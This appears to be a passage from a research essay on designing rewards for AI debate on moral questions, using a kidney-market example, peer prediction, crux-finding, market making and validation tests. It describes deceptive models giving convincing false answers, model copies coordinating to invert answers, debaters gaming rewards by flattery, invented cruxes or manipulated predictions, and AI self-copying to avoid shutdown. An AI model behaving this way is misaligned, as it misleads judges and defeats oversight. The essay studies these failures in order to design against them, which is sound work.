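For the kidney question, an expert that knows only that support is either 40% or 10% gives a 0.25 chance that the target says "permit". After a source says "permit", the expert raises this to 0.34. If the target then says "permit", the source scores ln(0.34/0.25) ≈ 0.31. With the same target answer, a source who said "forbid" would have lowered the expert's probability to 0.22 and scored about −0.13.

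In the experiments, the answers were passages of reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words long. The expert first read three earlier questions with both participants' answers to learn how the answers were related. The researchers then measured the probability the expert assigned to the target's actual text. The idea is that a well-informed source helps the expert predict less informed targets, much as someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

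Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this score. If all the models share a common prior, it is an equilibrium for participants to report their own answers honestly and for experts to report honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The other theorem drops the common prior. It assumes that the models' priors come from the same population and don't differ without limit, and shows that honesty is still approximately the best policy if there are enough participants and experts. With n participants and m experts, it is enough that

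m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, and L₀ limits how far two models' expectations can differ. ε is the most a participant could gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With two possible answers, I₀ and L₀ of 1 each, ε of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. Doubling I₀ and L₀ raises each number to about 2,800. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. The main experiments used far fewer models, often four participants and one expert.

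The experiments covered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and models ranging in size from 0.135 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

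In other tests, the researchers told some participants to give false but convincing answers. The AI judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on an informant for much of what a capable juror could work out alone, so the informant's honesty has a larger effect on the weak juror's predictions. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

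Using a larger expert could make the scores misleading. The correlation between an individual answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An AI judge of the larger size reached 0.24. The participants in this comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, so the larger expert was about as capable as they were. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers. For moral questions, such as those about kidney markets, designers would have to assume that the expert that did best on mathematics was also suitable.

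### What carries over to ethics

The accuracy results all come from questions with answer keys, which the researchers hid during scoring and training and used only to measure accuracy. Averaged by subject, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.33 across subjects outside science and engineering. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Because the score had almost no correlation with accuracy in the humanities, there is little reason to expect a high score to indicate a correct moral answer.

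Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because models' expectations differ less there. By that reasoning, moral questions should be among the hardest for it.

The theorems carry over more easily because they are about honesty. In ethics, an honest model reports the answer it actually reached, which may be a bad one. Researchers can test this part without an answer key. In the deception experiments, they knew which participants were dishonest because they had written the instructions. They could similarly give models a set of moral questions, tell some to argue for their own answer and others to defend an answer they reject, and see whether the score separates the two groups. If it did, that would show that peer prediction can detect insincere moral advice, which would be valuable even if it could not detect mistaken advice.

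### Coordinated answers and shared mistakes

Both theorems guarantee only that nobody gains by being dishonest alone. Suppose every member of the kidney panel swaps "permit" and "forbid" in both their answers and their predictions. Each answer is just as informative as before, so everyone earns the same score, but the designer concludes the opposite of what the panel believes. A hundred strangers could hardly coordinate this. Copies of one model could do it without communicating if training had taught them all the same habit, and an expert that learns from their earlier answers would adapt to the swap. Mixing in questions with known answers would expose a model that swapped all its answers, but not one that swapped only its moral answers.

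Dishonest participants can also win if there are enough of them. In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive participants scored better when they made up at least half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored better when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

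AI systems can agree for bad reasons without any intent to deceive. Suppose several models learned from the same web pages that most kidney sellers regret the sale, and each cites this in its answer. Before reading the source's answer, an expert might give the claim a 0.05 chance of appearing in the target's answer, then raise this to 0.50 after reading it. The source scores ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ 2.3 for including the claim, whether or not it is true. A model that gave a new and better argument would score almost nothing for it, because no other model's answer contains it.

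Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method merely rewards similarity. They used participants from different model families and balanced the numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and weak experts still did well. This is reassuring about models that resemble each other because they are copies, but less so about moral opinions, since different companies train their models on much of the same writing. Including people among the targets would help, because a source would then also have to predict answers that did not come from a language model.

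Respondents who care more about the verdict than about their score can manipulate the predictions. If ten of the hundred people on the kidney panel wanted "permit" to look surprisingly popular, they could predict support of 0.1%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny numbers, so the average prediction would fall from 25% to about 14%. The prediction score is meant to prevent this, because each of the ten would lose about 2.0 on it while the information score for "permit" would rise by only 0.55. Designers can also forbid extreme predictions, as Schoenegger and Verheyen did by setting a minimum of 1% for each answer.

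Debaters could do more damage, because they don't face that penalty. Suppose Debater A's reward is the information score of "permit" on a panel that hears the debate. A can raise it by winning supporters or by convincing the panel that other people won't be persuaded. A could do both by saying, "You can see that this is right, but most people are too squeamish to admit it." If actual support stays at 40% but the panel's average prediction falls from 25% to 15%, A's reward rises from 0.47 to 0.98. Debater B would benefit from exaggerating A's popularity. If B convinced the panel to expect 45% support, A's reward would fall to −0.12 with actual support still at 40%. Both debaters would then be arguing about what other people think instead of about the kidney question.

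### Scoring the panel instead of the debaters

Surprising popularity is therefore a poor reward for debaters. Their speeches are also unsuitable as reports for the truth serum, because a debater assigned a side is not giving its own answer.

The panel is a better place to use the serum, because its members have their own views and may be tempted to report more respectable ones. The designer can collect each member's answer and prediction privately after deliberation, pay everyone a basic fee, and add a bonus for high scores. The debaters receive nothing for the members' scores. If the serum works, the share who say "permit" will reflect the members' views more accurately, making it a better figure for scoring a debater's forecast of the panel. Given the results with people so far, designers should compare a panel that has this bonus with one on flat pay before relying on the serum.

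A designer could get similar reports from AI systems by asking copies of the model that have not taken part in the debate. Peer prediction could then reward those copies for reporting their own answers by scoring them against answers from people and models from several companies. This reward would be separate from the reward for debating, since a good advocate needs to argue for positions it does not hold.

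A designer can also use a surprisingly popular answer to decide what to investigate next. In the kidney case, the panel underestimated support for the market by 15 percentage points, about three times the sampling error for a hundred people. The designer can ask the 40 supporters privately what they think the others have missed. If many of them mention the same study of sellers' health, a checker can look it up and the panel can deliberate again with the result. If they say only that they had been embarrassed to admit their view, that helps explain why the panel underestimated support but gives the designer no new evidence about the market.

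## Rewarding debaters for finding what the disagreement turns on

A designer who asks the market's supporters what the rest of the panel has missed is looking for a crux, a claim that, once settled, would substantially change someone's answer to the main question. Designers could have the debaters look for cruxes, and reward them for finding claims that matter to the judge's answer, whether the claims turn out to be true or false and whichever side wins.

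This gives debaters a reason to mention things they would otherwise hide. Debater A, for example, gains by telling the judge that its case depends on sellers' health and suggesting how to investigate it.

### Factual cruxes and value cruxes

A crux can be a factual claim or a value judgment. For the judge in the debate about kidney sales, it might be the factual claim that sellers end up worse off, or the value judgment that poverty makes their consent invalid.

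*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast arguments about AI risk, divides premises more finely, into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A single phrase can combine several of these. "Sellers end up worse off" is a causal claim because it compares sellers with how they would have fared without the sale. It also depends on how "worse off" is defined. A seller might be less healthy but free of debt, and weighing the lost health against the cleared debt is a value judgment.

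Double crux is a procedure for finding a crux that two people share. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, developed it, and Duncan Sabien explained it publicly in *Double Crux* (2017). The two people first state their disagreement in concrete terms. Each then lists the beliefs behind their answer and asks which ones would change it if they were false. They compare lists, looking for a claim they disagree about that could change either person's answer. Each imagines being wrong about the claim and checks that their answer would change. They then look for evidence about the claim or repeat the procedure on the claim itself.

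Suppose two people would both have a credence of 0.15 that the market should be permitted if they knew sellers would end up worse off, and 0.75 if they knew sellers would not. One thinks it 90% likely that sellers would end up worse off, and the other thinks it 10% likely. Their current credences are therefore 0.21 and 0.69, and a conclusive study of what happens to sellers would bring them into full agreement. A claim that matters to only one person can't be expected to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a libertarian would stay at 0.80 whatever happened to sellers, while a judge now at 0.45 has an even chance of moving to 0.15 or 0.75. The gap between them is 0.35 now and would become either 0.65 or 0.05, which still averages 0.35.

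The support for double crux comes mainly from the experience of people who teach and use it. The status listed in Sabien's handbook version is "Preliminary/tentative". When a double crux conversation goes well, the benefit may come simply from giving people something to do other than win. It is also unclear how to continue if the disagreement turns out to be about what counts as evidence.

### Measuring how much a claim matters

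To pay for cruxes, designers need a number for how much a claim matters. One candidate is the expected reduction in the judge's uncertainty from settling it. The uncertainty in a credence p, measured in bits, is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5 and zero at complete certainty. If the judge gives the claim a probability c, and would have a credence of p_yes if it proved true and p_no if it proved false, the claim is worth

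V = H(p) − [c × H(p_yes) + (1 − c) × H(p_no)].

Three weeks after the debate, the kidney judge's credence was 0.45, which is an uncertainty of 0.99 bits. Suppose the judge sees an even chance that sellers end up worse off, and would move to 0.15 on learning that they do and 0.75 on learning that they don't. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.61 or 0.81 bits, or 0.71 on average, so settling this claim would reduce the judge's uncertainty by about 0.28 bits on average. Settling a claim about which hospitals would perform the operations might leave the judge at 0.43 or 0.47, an average reduction of about 0.001 bits.

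The judge's current credence should equal the probability-weighted average of the two possible later credences, as it does here. If the judge had answered 0.15 and 0.60 for two equally likely outcomes, the current credence would have to be 0.375, and the designer should ask again before paying anyone if the judge's stated credence was different.

Designers should reward debaters for the expected reduction in a judge's uncertainty rather than the actual reduction. A judge who hears surprising news and moves from a probability of 0.10 to 0.50 has learned a great deal, but their uncertainty has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

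Making a claim easier to check can also make it less informative. "Sellers end up worse off" might become "five years later, sellers report worse health than similar people who did not sell". Researchers could settle the new claim, but it leaves out debts and regrets, so the answer might move the judge only to 0.30 or 0.60. Its value would be 0.07 bits, a quarter of the original claim's value.

### Cruxes in the dispute about AI risk

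The Forecasting Research Institute made the best-developed use of such a measure in a study of disagreement about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament between specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. The two groups had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

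In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people to look for the cruxes. Half were worried about AI, with a median forecast of 25%, and half were skeptics, with a median of 0.10%. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued online and in video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views before suggesting cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030.

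Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the most promising ideas. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened, and the researchers calculated the implied chance of catastrophe if it didn't. In the researchers' worked example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a certain dangerous AI capability a 35% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it appeared and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. By the formula above, that question is worth about 0.015 bits, or 2% of her uncertainty, which is similar to the values of the highly ranked cruxes for the worried group.

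By the end, the medians were 20% for the worried participants and 0.12% for the skeptics, and several participants attributed their change to news about AI policy rather than the project's arguments. The median worried participant's own best question would remove about 5% of their uncertainty, and the median skeptic's would remove about 10%. The invented crux about kidney sellers removes 28%, which looks very optimistic by comparison. A crux that removed only 5% of the uncertainty would move the judge in the kidney example to about 0.32 or 0.58.

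No question was expected to bring the two groups much closer together, either. The best one was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Otherwise, the groups mostly had different cruxes. The worried participants cared more about progress in making AI safe, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that probably no single question would greatly reduce a large disagreement, because people who had such a question would already disagree less.

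Deliberately searching for cruxes still seems to help. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on AI risk and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight forecasters then rated the questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few forecasters.

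The method should also work for moral disputes, since it needs only a judge who can say how their credence would change. But the gains will probably be small there too. The two groups in the AI study could summarize each other's arguments well and still disagreed, partly because the skeptics trusted theoretical arguments with many steps less. A dispute about kidneys would surely leave similar differences, as well as differences in values.

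Forecasts in the AI study can eventually be checked against whether AI caused a catastrophe by 2100, which will show whether settling the cruxes made them more accurate. The kidney case has no such check, so the measure shows only what would change the judge's mind. If the judge would defer to a favorite novelist, the novelist's opinion would score many bits. A milder version of this problem appeared in the AI study, where one of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds. "Most doctors will come to accept the market" could likewise score well without giving any reason to accept it. Designers could ask the debater for the reason that would persuade the doctors, and score that instead.

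### Paying for arguments that move a prediction

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a way to reward informative arguments without asking anyone to name a crux. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will eventually think about a yes-or-no question. Another, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move this estimate as far as possible in either direction. The predictor then makes a new estimate, and the two repeat the process until the estimate stops changing. The adversary's reward at each step is the distance the estimate moved, and the predictor's reward depends on how close its estimates were to the person's final credence. After training, developers keep only the predictor.

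Suppose the predictor starts at 0.45. The adversary reports that many sellers suffer complications, which moves the estimate to 0.30 and earns 0.15. It then reveals that the figures come from unlicensed clinics, which moves the estimate back to 0.45 and earns another 0.15. The adversary has now earned 0.30, although the estimate ended where it started. Training is supposed to prevent this, because a good predictor will learn to expect the correction and stay at 0.45, so neither statement earns anything. If the estimate is stable, no available argument should move it much. Hubinger treats such an estimate as an approximation of the person's reflective equilibrium, though the person could still have settled on a wrong answer.

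The adversary also has to care only about its next reward. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Paul Christiano had found this flaw in an older proposal by Katja Grace, who suggested getting the truth from a liar by rewarding the liar whenever their information changes the listener's mind.

Under Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, designed for prediction markets, traders can't profit by moving a forecast back and forth or earn more by splitting their information into pieces. Each trader replaces the current forecast p with a new forecast p′. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives ln(p′/p) if the event happened and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it did not. The payments for a series of changes therefore add up to the payment for a single change from the first forecast to the last.

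But this rule needs an outcome, which a moral question lacks. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, generalize market making by judging each contribution again after all the information is in. In their example, a claim raises someone's credence from 0.1 to 0.4, and some further context lowers it to 0.2. A contributor whose pay depends on the immediate change will leave out the context. Now suppose the designer waits for the context and uses the final credence of 0.2 to weight Hanson's two payments. A contributor who made only the claim gets

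0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05.

A contributor who supplied the claim and the context together gets

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04.

Debaters no longer gain by leaving out context if someone else is likely to supply it. However, a debater can change the judge's final credence, whereas traders in an ordinary prediction market usually can't change the event they bet on. Whoever speaks last could therefore be rewarded for persuasion, much as they would be if the reward were for shifting the verdict. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show that a good point may go unsaid if defending it takes too much effort. In their example, a correct claim has a misleading refutation that is easy to make, and the reply that would rescue the claim takes more effort than it is worth. A difficult argument about consent could go unsaid for the same reason in a debate with a word limit.

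Tests with language models have only begun. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version without the training step and did not evaluate how well it worked. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test in which one copy of a model gave a judgment and a probability, and another copy argued to change them as much as possible. They stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

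Three of Gho and colleagues' five sets of questions were moral, and accuracy on these meant matching an existing label. On everyday dilemmas from online forums, the process raised accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points for the Qwen models and about 1 point for the GPT and Llama models. On questions about justice, the Qwen models gained 10 points, while the other two families lost about 1. These results provide little evidence about the incentives, because the researchers told the models what to aim for instead of training them on the rewards. They also assumed good faith and did not test deceptive traders. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offer theorems and a working server for trading information, but they did not measure whether their market improves people's answers.

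### Inventing a crux

The value of a crux depends on what the judge says they would think if it were settled, and debaters can influence that answer. Debater A might insist that everything depends on whether waiting lists would shrink, a point it expects to win. If the judge comes to agree that everything depends on this, the value of a side issue might rise from 0.001 bits to 0.28, even though nobody has learned anything about waiting lists.

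A debater would normally object if its opponent wrongly called a claim decisive. But if both debaters earn the reward for finding a crux, they may have no reason to object and could agree to call any claim decisive. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh face a similar problem, since the rewards in their mechanism are not zero-sum and any fixed group of contributors could collude. They let new contributors keep joining, so that somebody can profit by exposing the others. Debate designers could likewise bring in a third system and reward it for showing that the supposed crux doesn't matter.

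Debaters can also create the uncertainty they offer to remove. A judge with a credence of 0.02 that hospitals may take prisoners' kidneys without consent has only 0.14 bits of uncertainty. If a debater first raises that credence to 0.45, there are 0.99 bits to remove. One precaution is to ask people who have not heard the debate how the claim would change their credence. This would sometimes reward a good debater too little, though, because people may not see why a claim matters until someone explains it.

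Some of the most impressive cruxes will be factual questions that nobody can settle. For example, Debater B might say that the answer depends on whether a market would make people less generous over the next fifty years. A judge could reasonably care about that, but no study would prove the debater wrong. Designers could multiply a claim's value by the chance that a checker can settle it within a fixed time and budget. A claim worth 0.28 bits with a 5% chance of being settled would then earn 0.014 bits.

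### Settling the claim to see what happens

Designers can test factual cruxes more directly by settling the claim and seeing whether the judge's view changes as predicted. To avoid waiting years for a new study, they could use facts that a checker can look up but the judge does not know, such as what happened to sellers in Iran.

Suppose the kidney judge started at 0.45 and predicted a fall to 0.15 if sellers ended up worse off. The checker finds that they did, and the judge moves only to 0.38. If the opposite finding would have moved the judge equally far the other way, to 0.52, the claim was worth about 0.014 bits, a twentieth of the estimate, and the debater should lose most of its reward. But such a small change in one judge could easily be noise, so designers need to average over many judges.

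A judge who has predicted a credence of 0.15 may also report something close to it to seem consistent. A better design would have one group of judges make the predictions and a similar group hear the result. Even then, a failed prediction does not prove the debater cheated. People may sincerely misjudge what would change their minds, or think of new considerations when they see the evidence.

Nobody yet knows how accurate such predictions are in the dispute about AI risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, by checking whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

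### When the crux is a value

Judges who know the facts about sellers may still disagree about whether poverty makes consent invalid. Designers can't settle that claim, but they can test whether accepting it predicts people's verdicts on the market. Suppose 50 of the hundred people on the kidney panel accept the claim and 5 of them would permit the market, compared with 35 of the 50 who reject it. Knowing whether someone accepts the claim then reduces uncertainty about their verdict by 0.30 bits on average. This is decent evidence that the debaters have found a real division. It doesn't show that the claim explains the verdicts, because some people may have decided against the market first and adopted the claim to defend that decision.

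Finding this division is a success if the aim is to understand the dispute. Adversarial collaborations, in which scientists who disagree design a test together, often end in a similar way. In a survey of participants, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs and 24% that nobody had. The remaining 41% or so gave more complicated answers, and some of these participants had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Researchers have started using AI to help with adversarial collaborations, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

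Knowing more clearly what people disagree about can also be useful in practice. If the only remaining objection to a kidney market is that poverty forces people to sell, a country could buy only from people above a certain income. Some opponents might accept that market, although others would object that it denies poor people an option that richer people have. Someone who asks an AI system for advice could learn which answer follows from each view of consent, and decide for themselves.

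The debate would still not have produced a verdict. Rewarding debaters for finding value cruxes also gives them a reason to declare that a dispute is about values before anyone has checked the facts. Debater A could avoid the evidence about sellers' health by saying that the only question is whether people own their bodies. Designers should therefore reward a value crux only if the judges still disagree about it after learning the relevant facts.

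## Combining the criteria and testing them without an answer key

Designers who reward cruxes must still decide how much weight to give them relative to everything else the debaters did. The following table shows the results of the kidney case under each criterion, where p* is the idealized judge's credence.

| Criterion | Debater A | Debater B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on the day | 1 | 0 | A |
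| Shift on the day | 1.25 | −1.25 | A |
| Win after three weeks | 0 | 1 | B |
| Shift after three weeks | 0.65 | −0.65 | A |
| Endorsed shift | 0.85 | −0.85 | A |
| Idealized judge, if p* is 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.44 | A |
| Idealized judge, if p* is 0.40 | −0.37 | 0.37 | B |
| Argument quality, average mark | 0.70 | 0.63 | A |
| Argument quality, first four marks multiplied | 0.32 | 0.35 | B |
| Cost of honest concessions | 0 | 0.20 | B |
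| Brier score against the judge on the day (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.36 | A |
| Brier score against a random panel member (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.24 | B |
| Surprising popularity of the answer | 0.47 | −0.22 | A |
| Crux about sellers' health | 0.28 bits if A names it | 0.28 bits if B names it | Open |

Debater A leads in eight rows and Debater B in five, but counting rows is a poor way to choose between them. Six of A's leads come from a single judge's credences, so if that judge was careless, all six are unreliable. The winner on four of the criteria (the delayed verdict, the idealized judge, argument quality and calibration) also depends on the details of the calculation, so a designer who favored either debater could find a respectable formula that makes that debater win.

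### Sums, minimum standards and separate judges

The obvious way to combine criteria is a weighted sum. The components need a common scale because their ranges differ. If credences are capped at 0.99, a judge who starts at 0.30 can produce a shift of up to 5.44, while a quality mark can't exceed 1. With equal weights and without rescaling, A's lead of 2.50 on the shift reward would far outweigh its lead of 0.07 on quality.

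Suppose the designer uses components between 0 and 1, and gives argument quality a weight of 0.5, the judge's credence 0.3 and fairness to the opponent 0.2. Debater A has 0.70 for quality, 0.60 for credence and, say, 0.20 for fairness:

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.57.

Fairness is the weakest component here, because a debater can raise it with empty courtesy. A therefore replaces part of its argument with compliments and harmless concessions. Its fairness mark rises to 0.95, its quality mark falls to 0.50, and the judge's credence stays the same:

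0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.62.

A now gets a higher score for a worse case. Cutting the weight on fairness below about 0.13 would stop this trick from raising A's score, but a trick that lowered quality by only 0.05 would still raise it. The designer would also have to know how much each trick lowers quality before setting the weights.

The designer might instead set a minimum standard, requiring a quality mark of at least 0.60 before rewarding the verdict. The padded speech, at 0.50, earns nothing. The veto on factual errors described earlier is a standard of this kind. But A gains nothing from a mark above 0.60, so its mark will fall from 0.70 to 0.60 if that makes it more persuasive. Because marks are noisy, an argument that deserves exactly 0.60 will also fail about half the time. A model that never passes gets no signal to learn from, so the designer may have to start with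 a low standard and raise it.

A minimum standard also lets a judge fail both debaters, which a contest for the verdict does not. Elasky and Nakasako, who worked on the open consultancy experiments, looked at programming problems where both debaters had written wrong solutions. The AI judge was right about the solutions 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing consultants who did not answer each other. They suggest that when two confident opponents rebut each other, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. Two bad arguments about kidneys could easily have the same effect.

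Designers can also split the criteria among judges, so that one group reports credences, another marks the arguments, and a third marks fairness. This prevents a judge who likes A's conclusion from raising all of A's marks, but it does not stop the padding. If training picks one judge at random, with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three criteria, A's expected reward is again 0.57 without the compliments and 0.62 with them. Giving each group its own minimum standard would help more.

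Separate judges are useful only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI judges. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. A mix of people and AI systems that includes both supporters and opponents of the market seems better than several similar models.

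### Planting flaws and exchanging conclusions

Without an answer key, a test can discredit a criterion by showing that it rewards something everyone agrees is bad, such as a fallacy, but it cannot show that the criterion rewards correct moral answers.

Debater B might say, "If the market exploited people, the sellers would be poor. They are poor, so it exploits them." This argument is invalid whatever one thinks of the market, since sellers could be poor without being exploited. Debater A can make the same mistake by saying, "If the market respected people's choices, sellers would sign a consent form. They do sign one, so it respects their choices." The designer shows some judges the debate with one of these fallacies and others the same debate with a harmless sentence of equal length in its place. The debater should earn less in the version with the fallacy. If only B's fallacy lowers the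 reward, the judges are checking B's arguments more carefully than A's.

The best template for such a test is *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues. Its five datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialist subjects, with experts' notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. It tests whether AI models can tell that a solution is flawed and, separately, whether they can identify the flaw. Several models did about equally well at the first task, but GPT-4o was noticeably worse at the second. A judge who marks down an argument containing a planted fallacy should therefore have to name the fallacy, since they may have disliked the argument for some other reason.

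In the programming data, where the flawed arguments are about whether a program works, flaws were also harder to find when the conclusion was right. The best model identified the flaw in 77% of all the arguments, and the human expert baseline was 60%. For arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the figures were 40% and 26%. Some of this difficulty may come from ambiguity, since experts often disagreed about what the flaw was, but the pattern also fits the belief bias seen in people.

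Noticing a bias may not protect a judge from it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers built biases into one side of a debate. The 13 judges whose comments alluded to a bias sided with the biased debater 62% of the time, about as often as judges who noticed nothing. The eight judges who decided on the basis of inconsistencies sided with that debater only 25% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but eight is a small sample.

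Planting flaws in arguments can show that rewards for the verdict, the delayed verdict, the endorsed change or argument quality are unreliable, because all of these depend on judges who read the argument. It can't test a calibration score, which depends on a stated number and not on the speech around it. It also doesn't test the premises, because a debater can reason perfectly from a monstrous principle. As Recchia and colleagues acknowledge, introduced errors are partly artificial, so a trained debater's real tricks may look different.

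Judges may also have the opposite fault of responding to something that should not matter, such as which conclusion an argument reaches. To test for this, the designer writes two arguments with the same structure and equally strong support, one for the market and one against, and compares their marks. *MoReBench* reports that the experts who wrote its opposing cases ran a version of this test and found almost no difference. Suppose judges who start at 0.30 give an average of 0.72 to the argument against the market and 0.58 to the one for it. That gap is twice A's lead on average quality in the table, so the designer could learn very little from A's lead.

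This test can show that marks for argument quality or fairness are unreliable. It is much less informative about rewards for the verdict, because a verdict should depend on the conclusion. Judges may also have good reason to find one of the two arguments less plausible, so invented countries and policies make better material than arguments about kidneys. A criterion that gave every argument the same mark would pass, so designers should also test it on arguments with planted fallacies.

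### Contested facts with hidden answers

Designers can also test the criteria on a factual dispute that people feel strongly about but that has known answers. The judges don't see the answers, and the designer checks whether they give higher rewards to debaters on the true side.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge 121 claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the skeptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The judges' Brier scores were also better after debate, at 0.231 compared with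 0.335. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

The consultancy sessions show what this test could reveal about rewarding persuasion. Judges switched from a wrong answer 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the correct one, and gave up a correct answer 51% of the time when a consultant argued against it. A reward for changing the judge's mind would have gone to consultants arguing for the truth only somewhat more often than to those arguing for a falsehood.

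Average accuracy can hide opposite effects in different groups of judges. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs and had it judge factual debates, debate barely changed its overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the beliefs were true and fell from 13% to 8% when they were false. Designers should therefore report results separately for judges who start on each side of the question.

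They should also check that judges do better than they would by accepting what the AI says. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. The half who also received the model's suggestions for checking its answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75%.

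The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many participants took a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. A judge in the kidney debate who looks into Debater A's claims before giving a delayed verdict could make the same mistake. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, not a full debate, where an opponent might correct the problem. Still, judges in a validation test should not know which answer the model prefers.

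Designers can use hidden facts to discredit almost any criterion that produces a score, including calibration and peer prediction. If a criterion favors falsehoods about a virus, there is little reason to trust it on an ethical question about kidneys. The test doesn't work for judgments of value, and it is little help in assessing charity, since a debater can describe an opponent fairly and still be wrong. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. Designers could do only the second check on a value judgment. Elasky and colleagues treat transfer to less verifiable subjects as an untested hypothesis.

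### Moral questions that opinion has settled

Some moral disputes now look settled, such as whether Black and white people may marry each other. A designer could restage the 1958 American debate on that question and check which debater each criterion would have favored. The Brier score against public opinion does badly on this test, because it gave the reformer a penalty of 0.87.

Using convergence of opinion as a test assumes that people came to see something true, not that one side gained power or the other died out, and that present opinion won't reverse. Most people will grant both assumptions for interracial marriage, but the test's designers would naturally choose cases where they are confident their own side was right, so the test favors criteria that agree with present opinion.

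Finding suitable judges is difficult as well. People today know how the question was settled, and an AI model told to think like someone from 1958 has still been trained on later writing. Designers could train a model only on older texts, or recruit judges from places where the question is still open. The test can discredit criteria that rely on contemporary opinion, including judges' verdicts and agreement with a panel, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone still makes.

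### Training against the criterion

The tests so far use debaters who have not learned to exploit the criterion. A harder test is to train debaters on it while tracking other measures. If the score rises while the other measures get worse, the criterion is rewarding the wrong thing. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a model without a critic.

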